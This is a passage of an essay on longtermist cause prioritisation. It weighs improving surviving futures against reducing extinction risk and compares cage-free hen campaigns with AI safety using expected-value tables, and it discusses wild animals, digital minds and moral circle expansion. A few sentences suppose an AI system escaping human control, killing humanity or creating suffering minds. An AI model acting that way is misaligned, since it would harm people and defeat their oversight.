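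Another argument for two peaks is that possible futures differ greatly in size, but this only explains the peak near zero. A galactic civilisation might contain so many more lives than one confined to Earth that the smaller one's value would be close to zero by comparison. If the future's value is equally likely to fall in each of 27 orders of magnitude, there is about a 96% chance that it is below a tenth of the maximum, a 3.5% chance that it is between 10% and 90%, and a 0.2% chance that it is higher. Futures in the middle range supply about four-fifths of the expected value, so longtermists have reason not to ignore them.

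Defenders of Dichotomy can reasonably reply that if the best futures are far more valuable on the theory that implies Dichotomy, that theory should guide our choices even if it is probably false, because most of the expected value depends on it. But someone who takes seriously the theory that valorium is 1,000 times better than ordinary things should also give some probability to its being 100,000 times better, or ten billion times. If the probability falls by less than a factor of 100 each time the ratio rises by a factor of 100, the more extreme theories always matter more and the expected value has no limit. The reply also requires a way of comparing amounts of value between moral theories, and philosophers don't agree on one. Even if the reply succeeds, groups might still divide the resources.

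### How far a surviving future might fall short

If surviving futures can vary widely in value, there may be more room to improve them than to raise the chance of survival. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) makes this argument with two quantities, Surviving and Flourishing, which correspond to P and K. Surviving is the probability that we avoid a near-worthless future this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve.

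He suggests that Surviving is above 80% and Flourishing below 10%. If they were exactly 80% and 10%, eliminating all the risk would raise the chance of surviving by 20 percentage points. A surviving future would be worth 10% of the best feasible one, so the gain would be 2% of the best feasible future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating all the risk.

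The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. The first three rows below use MacAskill's figures, and the last two assume that surviving futures are better than he expects.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect Flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 |

MacAskill adds that a world that would have gone extinct without our help is probably badly coordinated or badly run, so its future would be worse than average, which lowers the value of saving it. He also expects work on Flourishing to be more neglected, since nearly everyone has selfish reasons to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but few people worry that a wonderful future might be much less good than it could have been.

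The most important number in the argument is the 10%. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defends the view behind it, that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. Even people who are rich, free and happy might lose most of that value through one mistake. They might own digital minds as property, or give them votes and lose control to them. They might fill the galaxy with blissful minds that have no knowledge or friendships, which would be a mistake if those matter too. If only bliss matters, the mistake would be to fill it with cultured lives instead. Some of these choices have no option that most reasonable moral views would accept as safe.

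The present gives some support to this worry. Material progress has been enormous, but factory farming may cause enough suffering to cancel most or all of the gains in human well-being. Opponents of abortion see a catastrophe in the more than 70 million abortions each year, and people who care equally about everyone in the world see one in the millions of children dying of preventable diseases. If any of these views is right, wealth alone has not prevented a huge moral failure.

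Forethought also gives a simple model in which the future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a very good one, at the 99.9th percentile, is worth about 0.48. The average is therefore only about 6.5% of a very good outcome, close to MacAskill's estimate. But much of this gap comes from assuming that the factors are independent. If a society that gets one factor right tends to get the others right, the average is higher, reaching about 17% of a very good outcome when all five factors are always equal. Multiplying the factors would also be wrong if a good society could make up for weakness in one with strength in another.

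A more basic reason to doubt the 10% is that it depends on which gambles we should accept. Forethought counts a future as half as good as the best one if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction. So if a future is worth 10% of the best, we should give it up for an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction. Forethought admits that its view isn't intuitively obvious, and that it implies preferring a 60–40 gamble between the best future and extinction to many guaranteed futures that seem wonderful. Someone who refuses such gambles will put Flourishing much higher, and may find that survival has more room for improvement after all.

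### Can anyone make a surviving future better?

MacAskill thinks the best objection to his argument is that Flourishing may be hard to improve, so he claims only that work on it is in the same ballpark as work on survival. His ratio of 36 means that Flourishing could be 36 times harder to improve and work on it would still be as valuable. If $1 billion removed 1% of the risk of not surviving, it would gain 0.02% of the best feasible future. To match that, $1 billion spent on Flourishing would have to raise it from 10% to 10.025%. Even that small increase would have to hold on average over the entire future, and nobody has measured how any project affects that average.

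The question dominated the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, held from 17 to 23 March 2025. Participants voted on whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by improving futures in which "we survive". David Manheim titled his contribution "...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?", and another participant noticed that people kept asking what anyone could do to make the future better.

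The vote is hard to interpret because people interpreted the statement differently. A footnote defined "our" to include all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so an AI that killed every human and built its own civilisation would count as survival. On that definition, most work on AI takeover counts as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. In the *Discussion Thread*, one participant voted against prioritising extinction prevention partly for this reason, while another ignored the footnote because they thought it changed the statement too much. MacAskill suggested separating four aims: ensuring that intelligent life has a future, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human control more likely.

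People in the thread who favoured preventing extinction mostly doubted that anything else would have predictable effects for long enough. Some also worried about forcing their own ideals on the future, since many ideals that seemed fine a century ago look bad now. Almost every moral view can support preventing extinction, but far fewer people would join a campaign to fill the universe with flourishing lives.

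People on the other side argued that the extinction of all intelligent life is very unlikely this century, and that few people are working out how to reach a worthwhile future after advanced AI arrives. Others doubted that the future would be good. If people treat digital minds as they now treat farmed animals, survival could lead to enormous suffering. One participant who saw no value in creating future beings for their own sake still wanted to improve the lives of those who will exist.

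The worry about imposing ideals applies more to some projects than to others. A campaign to make one religion or ideology permanent would be dangerous if its supporters were wrong. MacAskill would first aim for what he calls viatopia, rather than any particular ideal society. In viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions after careful thought. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests steps with similar aims, such as requiring governments to renew treaties on space and digital minds at intervals, and temporarily banning claims to resources in space. Such steps would help even if people don't yet know what the best future looks like, provided that those who decide later have better judgement.

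The worry about lasting effects is harder to answer, but it applies to AI safety as well. Someone who believes that only extinction has lasting effects should follow a narrower rule than Maxipok and maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. That rule would give little reason to work on AI alignment, because preventing an AI takeover mainly changes who runs the future (see "Whether what happens this century would last").

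The two aims often overlap. *jackva's quick takes* questioned whether the debate was worth having in public, since most work on existential risk, broadly understood, should both reduce extinction risk and improve the futures in which we survive. For example, preventing a dictator from seizing power with AI could increase both P and K. This overlap makes it less urgent to decide which aim matters more, but donors still have to compare projects that mainly serve one of them, such as pandemic refuges and laws on the treatment of digital minds.

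### Which causes gain

If the future isn't binary, longtermists have reason to consider more than the probability of catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that they should work on all "grand challenges", which are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Existential risks qualify, and so might the legal rights of digital beings, the division of resources in space, and the institutions that govern the world when AGI arrives. Several of these depend on how a lock-in happens, which the section "Whether what happens this century would last" explains. The practical advice is to delay lock-ins that people would regret and improve those that will happen anyway.

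Giving up Maxipok changes priorities within longtermist work more than it changes the importance of AI. Advanced AI could determine who holds power, which values become permanent and how soon people settle space, so someone who gives up Maxipok will probably still spend much of their time thinking about it. They might fund fewer projects that only prevent AI systems from escaping control, and more that prevent companies or governments from using obedient AI systems to rule everyone else.

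Bednets and cage-free campaigns gain nothing from this merely because they help someone now. Trajectory impact counts only what makes the long-run future better, and the comparison between long-run and present-day work is as lopsided as before. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, $1 billion spent on improving institutions would beat $1 billion of bednets if it made the future better by more than one part in four quintillion. Even with 10¹⁴ lives, one part in 400 million would be enough. A present-day cause can compete on these terms only if its effects last. Better treatment of animals might lead people to care about a wider range of beings permanently, and "Animals in the long-run future" covers how likely that is. Otherwise, the case for helping animals or poor people now has to rest on the good it does within their lifetimes.

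## Present-day animal welfare against AI risk in one calculation

Work for farmed animals has a strong case if it is judged only by the good it does within the lifetimes of those it helps. Philanthropists spend about $400 million a year on ending factory farming, or about 0.04 cents for each animal that dies in it. People who compare this work with AI safety usually look at campaigns to get egg-laying hens out of cages, because those campaigns have the most evidence behind them.

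### What a dollar does for hens

A hen in a battery cage has too little room to flap her wings. In a cage-free barn she can walk about, though usually indoors and in a crowd. Campaigners press supermarkets, hotel chains and food manufacturers to promise to buy only cage-free eggs by a certain date, and then to keep the promise. According to Open Philanthropy's *Crunch time for cage-free*, 45% of American hens, 62% of European hens and 82% of British hens were cage-free in 2025, up from about 13%, 44% and 50% a decade earlier. Fewer than a thousand people worldwide campaigned full-time, about as many as now work on AI alignment and control.

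Saulius Šimčikas (2019), in *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*, estimated what campaigns up to the end of 2018 had achieved. For hens, his calculation comes down to

hen-years per dollar = hens covered × share of promises kept × years the change lasts ÷ cost

He thought the promises covered 240 to 390 million hens that would otherwise have been in cages, and that companies would keep 48 to 84% of those promises. The campaigns had cost $36 to $84 million. He expected the change to last 15 years on average, until a law made the promise redundant, the company went bankrupt, or something else ended its effect. Using the middle of each range and 15 years gives about 52 hen-years per dollar, and his full simulation gives 54.

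The 15 years is a guess, and he gives a range of 4 to 36. He also left out the future cost of holding companies to their promises. One large charity assumes this costs as much as winning the promises, which would halve the result.

A dollar donated today may do much less good than the average past dollar did, so Grilo (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare*, divides the 54 hen-years per dollar by five to get 10.8. The divisor comes from Open Philanthropy's judgement that extra money for farmed animals does about a fifth as much good per dollar as Šimčikas's average.

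Other evidence gives a roughly similar figure. The Humane League's *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns* reports that the charity spared about two hens from cages per dollar between 2015 and 2024, including the cost of enforcing promises. The charity doesn't multiply this by the number of years each change lasts. If each lasts five years, the result is about 10 hen-years per dollar. The charity has not published the underlying data.

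A commenter on Open Philanthropy's article got 9.2 by dividing the hens spared so far by a rough estimate of campaigners' pay. The commenter counted ten years for each of 300 million birds from several generations, although laying hens live for only a year or two. There are 150 million fewer hens in cages at any one time, and using that number in the same calculation gives about 4.6.

Past success may not continue. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, a review of the evidence, counts over 2,750 cage-free promises worldwide, of which companies had carried out about 1,400 by September 2025. But of the 1,116 promises due by the end of that year, companies had reported fulfilling only 16%. The Humane League (2026) puts the share fulfilled at 92% for promises due in 2024 or earlier. The companies that set early deadlines may have been the most willing to go cage-free.

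FarmingUK's *Global food giants lag behind on animal welfare commitments, report warns* describes a benchmark of 149 food companies in which 69% of those that use eggs had promised to go cage-free and 18% had fully done so. Progress is slowest in Asia. A campaigners' press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), lists ten multinationals that promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025 but have not confirmed doing so in Asia. Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America but only 7% in Asia and Oceania, on 2023 figures, and plans to drop its global promise. Animal Charity Evaluators expects campaigns to work less well where people buy eggs in informal markets and where the companies easiest to persuade have already agreed. So 10 hen-years per dollar is reasonable for an illustration, but nobody has shown that the next campaign will achieve it.

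### How much a hen's year counts

To compare hens with people, a donor needs an exchange rate between them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to provide part of that rate by estimating welfare ranges. An animal's welfare range is the gap between the best and worst states it can be in at a given moment, expressed relative to a human's. Rethink Priorities used the average welfare of a person in full health as the best human state.

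Nobody can measure how intense an animal's feelings are, so the researchers looked for indirect signs. They started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals learn or choose between options. From these theories, they identified traits that might go with more intense feelings, including complex decision-making and a rich emotional life. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of about a hundred such traits in 11 farmed species, and used the results in several models. They then adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience time faster than people do, and for the chance that a species feels nothing at all.

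The estimates compare how strongly an animal and a person can feel at a given moment. The median for chickens is 0.332, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.002 to 0.869. The median is 0.515 for pigs and 0.031 for shrimp. The figure for chickens doesn't mean that one person is worth three chickens, because people live much longer.

These numbers assume that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Rethink Priorities argues that dropping the first assumption would cut the estimates by only about two thirds, because experiences matter on most other theories too. Dropping the second could cut them by any amount.

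The method is also crude. It scores most traits as present or absent, so a hen's care for her chicks counts the same as a human parent's. There is no independent way to check the results, and Rethink Priorities calls them placeholders.

*Weighing Animal Worth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people rarely study the moral weight of animals unless they already care unusually strongly about animals. It predicts that a research group without that background would find much lower weights. In reply, a co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities said that he had first valued a year of human life at about 300 chicken-years, and that the research had moved him to about three. The critic suspected that even 300 was an unusually animal-friendly starting point, though he later became less sure. Others pointed out that the same complaint could apply to people who study global poverty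 or future generations.

The complaint is a good reason to want sceptics to repeat the work, but we can't infer from it what they would find. A donor who doubts the estimates can use a lower one and see whether the choice of cause changes. Using the co-chief executive's original ratio makes the hen's side of the comparison about a hundred times smaller.

The last input is how much better a year is for a hen without a cage. Animal Charity Evaluators judges the improvement very likely to be significant, even though more hens die in cage-free barns while farmers are learning to run them. To illustrate its method, Rethink Priorities assumes that a caged hen is 50% as badly off as a hen can be, and that a cage-free hen is 25% as badly off as a hen can be. The improvement is then 25% of the negative half of a hen's welfare range.

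Grilo gets a far bigger gain. He takes estimates of how many hours hens spend in four grades of pain, weights each grade by its intensity, and adds something for pleasure. On his scale, a year of practically maximal happiness scores 1, a year in a battery cage −1.69, and a cage-free year −0.33. Moving a hen from a battery cage to a cage-free system therefore gains 1.36 per year, which he multiplies by 0.332 to get 0.45 healthy human years. After a small correction for the extra hens needed to lay the same number of eggs, he estimates that cage-free campaigns produce 4.6 healthy human years per dollar.

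That result depends heavily on his pain weights. When he treated disabling pain as ten times worse, as he had in earlier work, the result was about 16. If the hens would otherwise live in furnished cages, which are less bad than battery cages, it falls to 1.6. His figures also do not fit well with Rethink Priorities' conversion into human years, which assumes that an animal's worst state is as far below neutral as its best is above. On that scale, nothing could score below −1. Animal Charity Evaluators cites another estimate of 0.7 healthy years per dollar, so 4.6 is better treated as an optimistic estimate than a central one.

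### The two causes side by side

The following illustration uses round numbers and a cautious figure for the improvement. A dollar improves 10 hen-years, the welfare range is 0.33, and leaving the cage gains a hen a tenth of the negative half of her range:

10 × 0.33 × 0.1 = 0.33 healthy human years per dollar

Suppose that $1 billion of AI safety work cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. This is ten times the reduction that Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume, but a tenth of what the same spending would achieve if it removed 1% of the 10% risk that Ord estimates. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today and assume that each has 40 years left, extinction would destroy 320 billion years of life. A 1-in-10,000 reduction saves 32 million of those years, or 0.032 years per dollar.

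If we also count future people, the result depends on how long humanity would survive. If the population stays at 8 billion, each century contains 800 billion years of life. With a constant extinction risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries, as "Whether what happens this century would last" explains, and a dollar gains 0.4 years of life. If the risk falls to 0.01% per century after this one, survival is worth 10,000 centuries and a dollar gains 800 years.

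| Whose lives count on the AI side | AI safety, years per dollar | Against hens at 0.33 | Against hens at 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 0.032 | Hens ahead 10 times | Hens ahead 140 times |
| Future people too, 20% risk every century | 0.4 | Almost equal | Hens ahead 11 times |
| Future people too, 0.01% risk after this century | 800 | AI ahead 2,400 times | AI ahead 170 times |

So two donors can accept the same figures for hens and for this century's AI work and still reach opposite conclusions if they expect different levels of risk in later centuries. AI safety can be ahead even if the future is much less safe than the bottom row assumes. If $1 billion still reduces risk by 0.01 percentage points, AI safety matches the cautious figure for hens when later risk is about 24% per century, and Grilo's figure when it is about 1.7%. It beats each figure when later risk is below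 that level.

AI safety comes out ahead even of Grilo's figure for hens if the chance of the bottom row is above about half a per cent, so the donor doesn't need to think a safe future is likely either. The section "From expected value to a division of money and careers" discusses whether it is wise to let such a small chance decide.

Bednets come last in all three rows. Grilo puts GiveWell's top charities at about 0.01 healthy years per dollar, a third of what AI safety gains here for people already alive. A donor who cares only about present beings would therefore choose hens first if they include animals, and AI safety if they include only people. A modest change in the risk figure could reverse the second choice.

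The comparison treats every year of human life as a year in good health and leaves out animals that might live in the far future, which "Animals in the long-run future" covers.

### Where the order changes

The amount of risk that $1 billion removes is the least certain number in the illustration. Nobody can observe a fall of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of extinction, whereas campaigners can count the hens that have left cages. The first and third rows below use the assumptions based on Ord and on Greaves and MacAskill. The last row uses the pessimistic inputs that Greaves and MacAskill considered unreasonable.

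| Risk removed by $1 billion (percentage points) | People alive now | 20% risk every century | 0.01% risk after this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.4 | 800 |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | 0.04 | 80 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.00000003 | 0.0000004 | 0.0008 |

If work for hens yields 0.33 years per dollar, AI safety comes out ahead only if it lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.1 points when only living people count, or about 0.008 points under constant risk. Informed people might defend estimates on either side of both thresholds, so those two columns can't settle the choice between the causes. If later centuries are safe, the threshold falls to about 0.000004 points, or 0.00006 with Grilo's figure for hens. AI safety then stays ahead unless the work is hundreds or thousands of times less effective than the illustration assumes, or makes extinction more likely.

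The welfare range matters most where the result is close. At the 300-to-1 ratio, the cautious figure for hens drops to 0.003 years per dollar, and AI safety does ten times better even counting only people alive now. With Grilo's other inputs, the same ratio gives 0.05, and hens stay slightly ahead. A high welfare range of 0.869 raises Grilo's figure to 12, which is still far below 800. Someone who believes in a safe future can therefore use the highest plausible value for chickens from Rethink Priorities' models and still put AI first.

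### Urgency, and people in cages

People often argue for prioritizing AI over animals without using these numbers. In a forum debate about animal welfare and global health, one commenter argued that we are at a hinge in history, where work on AI matters far more now than it will later, while animal suffering grows only slowly. The commenter compared spending on animals now to reupholstering the back seat of a car speeding down a mountain road with no driver.

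Urgency alone can't settle the choice between AI risk and animal welfare. Helping hens is also urgent in one sense, because emptying a cage in 2040 does nothing for a hen who spends this year in it. If the chance to reduce AI risk is about to disappear, that is a reason to act now, but the value of acting still depends on what happens if humanity survives. In the middle row of the first table, a donor who was certain that this was the last chance to act on AI could still do as much good by helping hens.

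The same commenter held that no amount of animal suffering adds up to any amount of human suffering. This view gives animals a welfare range of zero, so it ranks helping hens last whether or not we live at an unusually influential time.

*How much current animal suffering does longtermism let us ignore?* proposes a way to check which of these beliefs a person is relying on. Suppose farmers kept millions of people in the equivalent of battery cages for their whole adult lives, and campaigners could free them. Would you still put the long-run future first? The post treats a thousand caged hens as equivalent to one caged person, a much lower weight for hens than Rethink Priorities' median. Its author, who sits on the board of a charity that runs cage-free campaigns, considers three possible answers. The author favours putting significant resources into helping both the people and the hens, can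 see a case for leaving both in their cages, and suspects that the choice to help only the people comes from being used to factory farming and liking cheap meat.

If the caged hens were people, and campaigns could help them at the same cost, the benefit would triple, to 1 year per dollar on the cautious inputs or about 14 on Grilo's. AI safety would still come first at 800 years per dollar, so anyone who sets hens aside for that reason should, to be consistent, be prepared to leave the people in cages too. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to doubt the estimate of 800 or reject the rule of always choosing the option with the highest expected value.

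In the comments, a longtermist who works on AI replied that people like him already make this choice about humans. He cited an estimate that 24.9 million people live in slavery. He thinks that is terrible, but he works on AI because he believes he can do more good there. Others mentioned the nearly 10% of the world's population in extreme poverty, and the people of North Korea. Working on one problem means leaving many others alone, but it doesn't show indifference to them.

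This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, and the author mostly accepts it. The post criticises only people who would divert money to caged humans but not to hens. Its author also thinks comfort and self-interest might lead people to neglect animals in favour of the future. Commenters doubted this, since a career in AI safety can demand as much sacrifice as one in animal advocacy, and the longtermist thought his own life would be more comfortable if he earned money and gave it to animal or poverty charities. The worry about self-interest seems to apply better to estimates of the welfare range, because nearly everyone who judges how much a hen can suffer also eats eggs.

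The post also raises the worry that the future will always look larger than the present, so each generation will have the same excuse to leave animals in their cages. The longtermist compared this to refusing to help people in Africa because people in South America would need help afterwards. The figures in the illustration allow a more specific answer. Reducing a 20% risk by 0.01 percentage points removes one part in 2,000 of it. If risk later fell to 0.01% per century and $1 billion could still remove one part in 2,000, it would gain only 0.4 years per dollar, not 800. Even under the assumption that puts AI so far ahead today, preventing extinction would lose nearly all of its lead once the risk had fallen that far, and a donor in that safer century might well choose to help hens instead.

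## Animals in the long-run future

The illustration with hens and AI safety counted future people but no future animals. A vast future might also contain vast numbers of animals, and if animals matter at all, its size is then not in itself a reason to put humans first. In *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?*, Rowe (2020) concludes that people who accept both longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, should care mostly about wild animals. Rowe is not himself committed to either view.

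### How much wild animals weigh

Rowe starts with estimates of how many wild animals are alive today, and leaves out farmed animals because he assumes farming will end soon. He then applies two discounts. One is the probability that a kind of animal has any welfare at all, so a fish with a 50% chance of feeling anything counts as half. The other is a moral weight, for readers who think animals feel less than people do or simply matter less. He calls the weights he chose fairly arbitrary.

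His most conservative estimate excludes insects and plankton and applies both discounts to the remaining animals. Wild animals still count for as much as 1.6 trillion people, about 200 times the number of people alive. If the human population grew by 1.25% every year, it would need around 500 years to reach that number. Since Earth probably can't support much more than ten billion people, this would also require about 160 worlds, each with ten billion people and no animals.

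The factor of 200 is uncertain because it depends on how feeling varies with brain size. According to one calculation posted on the EA Forum, Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges rise with roughly the 0.188th power of an animal's neuron count, so an animal with a thousandth of our neurons has 27% of our welfare range. If welfare range were proportional to neuron count, the figure would be 0.1%, or 270 times lower. Rowe sees no good reason to discount animals by their neurons, and suggests that animals that are worse at solving problems might need stronger pain to learn from. He acknowledges that this is speculative, though the opposite view is also speculative.

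For people who accept his weights, the case for preventing extinction depends on whether wild animals have good lives. If they do, preventing a disaster that kills only humans is far less important than preventing one that kills the animals too. If their lives are bad, the main reason to keep humanity alive is that nobody else is likely to help them. Bad lives are a real possibility, because many species produce huge numbers of young that starve or get eaten within days. If animals are given 200 times as much weight as people, the total is negative when the average animal life is more than a two-hundredth as bad as the average human life is good. Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at the research group Wild Animal Initiative, thinks it somewhat more likely than not that wild animals' lives are bad overall, but says he is very uncertain.

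### Whether animals would leave Earth

Rowe's numbers are for Earth alone. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, at ten billion lives per century, there will be 10¹⁴ future people, which is Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. Wild animals would then count for about 160 times as much as future people. But Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ people, and a million years of animals on Earth would count for about one 60-millionth as much as that many people. So unless animals spread into space too, Earth's animals look negligible in the large scenarios that make AI safety look astronomically valuable.

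People who settle other planets might bring animals with them. Settlers could farm animals for protein or turn lifeless planets into living ones, and any thriving ecosystem soon contains far more animals than people. If each settled world had ten billion people and as many animals as Earth, a 1 in 160 chance that settlers bring ecosystems along would give animals as much expected weight as people.

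A commenter on Rowe's post disagreed with this picture of settlement, arguing that machines travel between stars far more easily than animals do and that most of the usable energy and material is not on planets. People who could cross interstellar space would already have meat without animals, and could enjoy nature in virtual reality for much less than it costs to build a biosphere. If humans settled other stars, they would probably go as minds running on computers. The commenter accepted odds of about 80% for this.

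The remaining 20% would easily be enough for Rowe's argument if biological people were the only alternative to animals, but digital minds change the comparison. On Bostrom's figures, one star could support 10²⁵ simulated people at a time, with six trillion times the moral weight of all the animals on an Earth-like planet. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of such a civilisation would outweigh a certainty of animals on every settled world. Rowe wrote that digital minds would matter most only if their populations became as enormous as those of animals. He doubted this would happen, but admitted he had read little about it.

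So Rowe's argument succeeds against longtermists who expect humanity to stay on Earth or to take its ecosystems with it, but not against those who expect digital minds to fill the galaxy. It still shows that the second group can't assume the future will be mainly human. Rowe replied to the commenter that our machine descendants might simulate animals, including their suffering. Other digital minds might resemble neither people nor animals. If most future minds are of a kind people now ignore, it matters a great deal whether those in power come to care about them.

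### The case for widening the moral circle

Moral circle expansion is work to widen the set of beings whose interests people and institutions consider. In 2018, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how to do this, argued on the EA Forum that it was probably a better use of longtermists' effort than preventing extinction from AI. The co-founder accepted that the future is enormously important but denied that it would be very good.

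The main worry is that powerful beings, who have used weaker ones throughout history, may go on doing so when the weaker ones are digital. They might want sentient workers, experimental subjects, game characters, or hostages whose suffering would frighten a rival. A program that runs an asteroid mine might be able to suffer but have no face or voice to arouse sympathy. Technology might make such minds unnecessary, as it could factory farms, and the essay's author does not expect factory farming of biological animals to last into the far future. But the author gives less weight than most longtermists to the hope that efficiency will remove all reasons for cruelty, and on balance puts the expected value of the far future close to zero.

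80,000 Hours had argued that even people who doubt that the future will be good have reason to secure survival, because later generations can study the question and decide. The essay answers that keeping options open is only valuable if later generations are likely to choose well, so the argument gives no reassurance to people who expect them to choose badly.

The table shows how much it matters if the future is only slightly good on average. Suppose that a future in which humanity survives is worth either +100 or −100, and that humanity is nearly certain to survive. The last two columns show what a donor gains by reducing extinction risk by one percentage point, and by moving one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one.

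| Chance that a surviving future is good | Average value | One point less extinction risk | One point moved from bad to good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | +1 | not possible |
| 95% | 90 | +0.9 | +2 |
| 75% | 50 | +0.5 | +2 |
| 55% | 10 | +0.1 | +2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 45% | −10 | −0.1 | +2 |

For an optimist, changing values does about twice as much good per percentage point as preventing extinction. The essay gives this factor of two little weight because estimates in this field often differ by factors of thousands. For someone who thinks good and bad futures are almost equally likely, changing values does at least 20 times as much good per percentage point.

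But a future worth close to zero compared with the best possible one can still be worth far more than anything a donor can do today. At 55%, survival is worth a tenth of what an optimist expects. A tenth of 10²⁴ lives is 10²³, so AI safety would still beat bednets by a huge margin. Doubts about the future therefore weaken the case for preventing extinction mostly relative to other longtermist work. They barely affect its lead over bednets and cage-free campaigns until the future's average value falls to zero.

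If the expected value of a surviving future is negative, anything that makes survival more likely does harm in expectation, and the harm is as astronomical as the benefit was in the positive case. In the formula in "Whether the future is either worthless or near-perfect", K is negative, so a larger P makes things worse. Trajectory impact, which comes from making a surviving future better, keeps its value. The essay therefore recommends working on the quality of the future. AI safety could also improve that quality, since an AI system that escaped human control might create suffering minds to do its work. Whether preventing the escape would help depends on whether people would treat such minds better than the AI system would.

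Nobody has good evidence about which row of the table is right. The essay describes its estimates as mostly intuitions and says that readers with different intuitions could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. Someone who thinks the average might be just above or just below zero should put little trust in its sign, and has good reason to prefer projects that help in either case.

### Whether values are harder to change than machines

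The essay's other argument is that few people were working on moral circle expansion. Only one organisation in effective altruism, the author's own, was explicitly devoted to it, while several worked on AI alignment. The size of the gap depends on which work counts as moral circle expansion. Spending on AI alignment was about $6.6 million in 2016, and Animal Charity Evaluators' top-recommended charities spent about $7.5 million. If those charities' campaigns for farmed animals also widen the moral circle, the two causes were about the same size. The author expected the gap to grow in any case, because everyone has a selfish reason to want AI under control, but few people have one to care about strange minds.

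The author thinks the best objection is that technical research may be easier than social change. Alignment is a technical problem, and companies that build AI have already shown interest in solutions. People who want to widen the moral circle have to change what large numbers of others care about, and the change has to last. By 2018 alignment research had also achieved more. The author concedes that alignment is probably a little more tractable, but argues that neglectedness and the doubtful value of the future outweigh this.

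A related objection is that work on values can wait, because people will have plenty of time to widen their moral concern once researchers have AI under control. The reply is that developers may fix an AI system's values when they build it, so later changes in people's values may come too late. Such a lock-in would also preserve whatever moral progress people had made by then, which answers the complaint that moral progress is easily undone. Both replies work only if lock-in comes soon, before a campaign's effects fade.

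By 2026, AI risk and animal welfare had become harder to separate. If AI systems will make many of the decisions that affect animals and digital minds, the values of those systems may matter more than the public's, and people who want to widen the moral circle have to think about how companies train AI.

### The debate of March 2026

During the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), held from 23 to 29 March, participants voted on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". In the announcement, the statement had included the word "probably", meaning a 70% chance. The organiser deliberately left "AGI" and "goes well" undefined in the discussion thread, *AGI & Animals* (2026), and people disagreed partly because they interpreted these terms differently.

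People voted on a scale from full disagreement to full agreement. The organiser posted the final vote as a chart on 30 March, with no yes-or-no count. Steven Rouk, a participant, saw a slight majority disagreeing. He noticed one cluster who mostly disagreed and another who slightly agreed, with very few who mostly agreed.

The most common argument against the statement was that two centuries of technological progress have made humans far richer but have also produced factory farming. Those who agreed mostly expected abundance to make factory farming uneconomic, or expected a very intelligent AI system to recognise that animals matter. One participant pointed out that the statement could be true for two reasons. The methods that make AI safe for people might also make it safe for animals, which he doubted, or a world in which people thrive might simply be rich enough to stop farming animals,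 which he thought more likely.

*Best of*, the organiser's selection from the 18 posts written for the debate, includes four that take very different positions.

**Aidan Kankyoku**, an animal advocate, thinks the statement has about a 70% chance of being right, but that this is far too low for advocates to relax. If there is a 70% chance that AI goes well for people, and a 70% chance that it then goes well for animals, the chance of both is only 49%. Even a 10% chance of disaster for animals would justify a great deal of work to prevent it. He argues that animal welfare is now part of making AI go well, because AI will decide what happens to animals.

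**Eckerström Liedholm** puts the probability at about 30%. He thinks the most likely way for AI to go well for people is for developers to align it with values close to those of an average person today, who tolerates factory farms and ignores suffering in the wild. An AI system that adopted those values would do the same, and if people's values then became locked in, nothing would correct the mistake. He sees two ways for animals to do well. People might stay free to change their values and come to care about more beings, or they might help animals by accident, for instance by switching to meat grown from cells because it is cheaper.

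His definitions help keep the figure low. He counts AI as going well for people if they end up at least as well off as they are now, but as going well for animals only if their lives become meaningfully better than today and contain more good than bad. A future that changed nothing would therefore count as a success for people and a failure for animals. Someone who used the same standard for both might give a noticeably higher number without disagreeing with him about any fact.

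**Jim Buhler** voted 0% because he thinks nobody has grounds for a belief either way, not because he expects things to go badly. In his post on whether AI safety work helps animals, he argues that animal farming exists only because humans are in charge, so preventing an AI takeover means more farmed animals, at least for a while. For safety work to help animals overall, people would have to improve the lives of wild animals enough to outweigh this. They might intervene in nature deliberately, or destroy habitats whose inhabitants are better off not being born. But such interventions could easily backfire, and nobody knows whether human expansion would leave more wild animals or fewer. One writer had put the chance that it would benefit them at about 65%, and Buhler sees nothing that makes 65% more reasonable than 37%.

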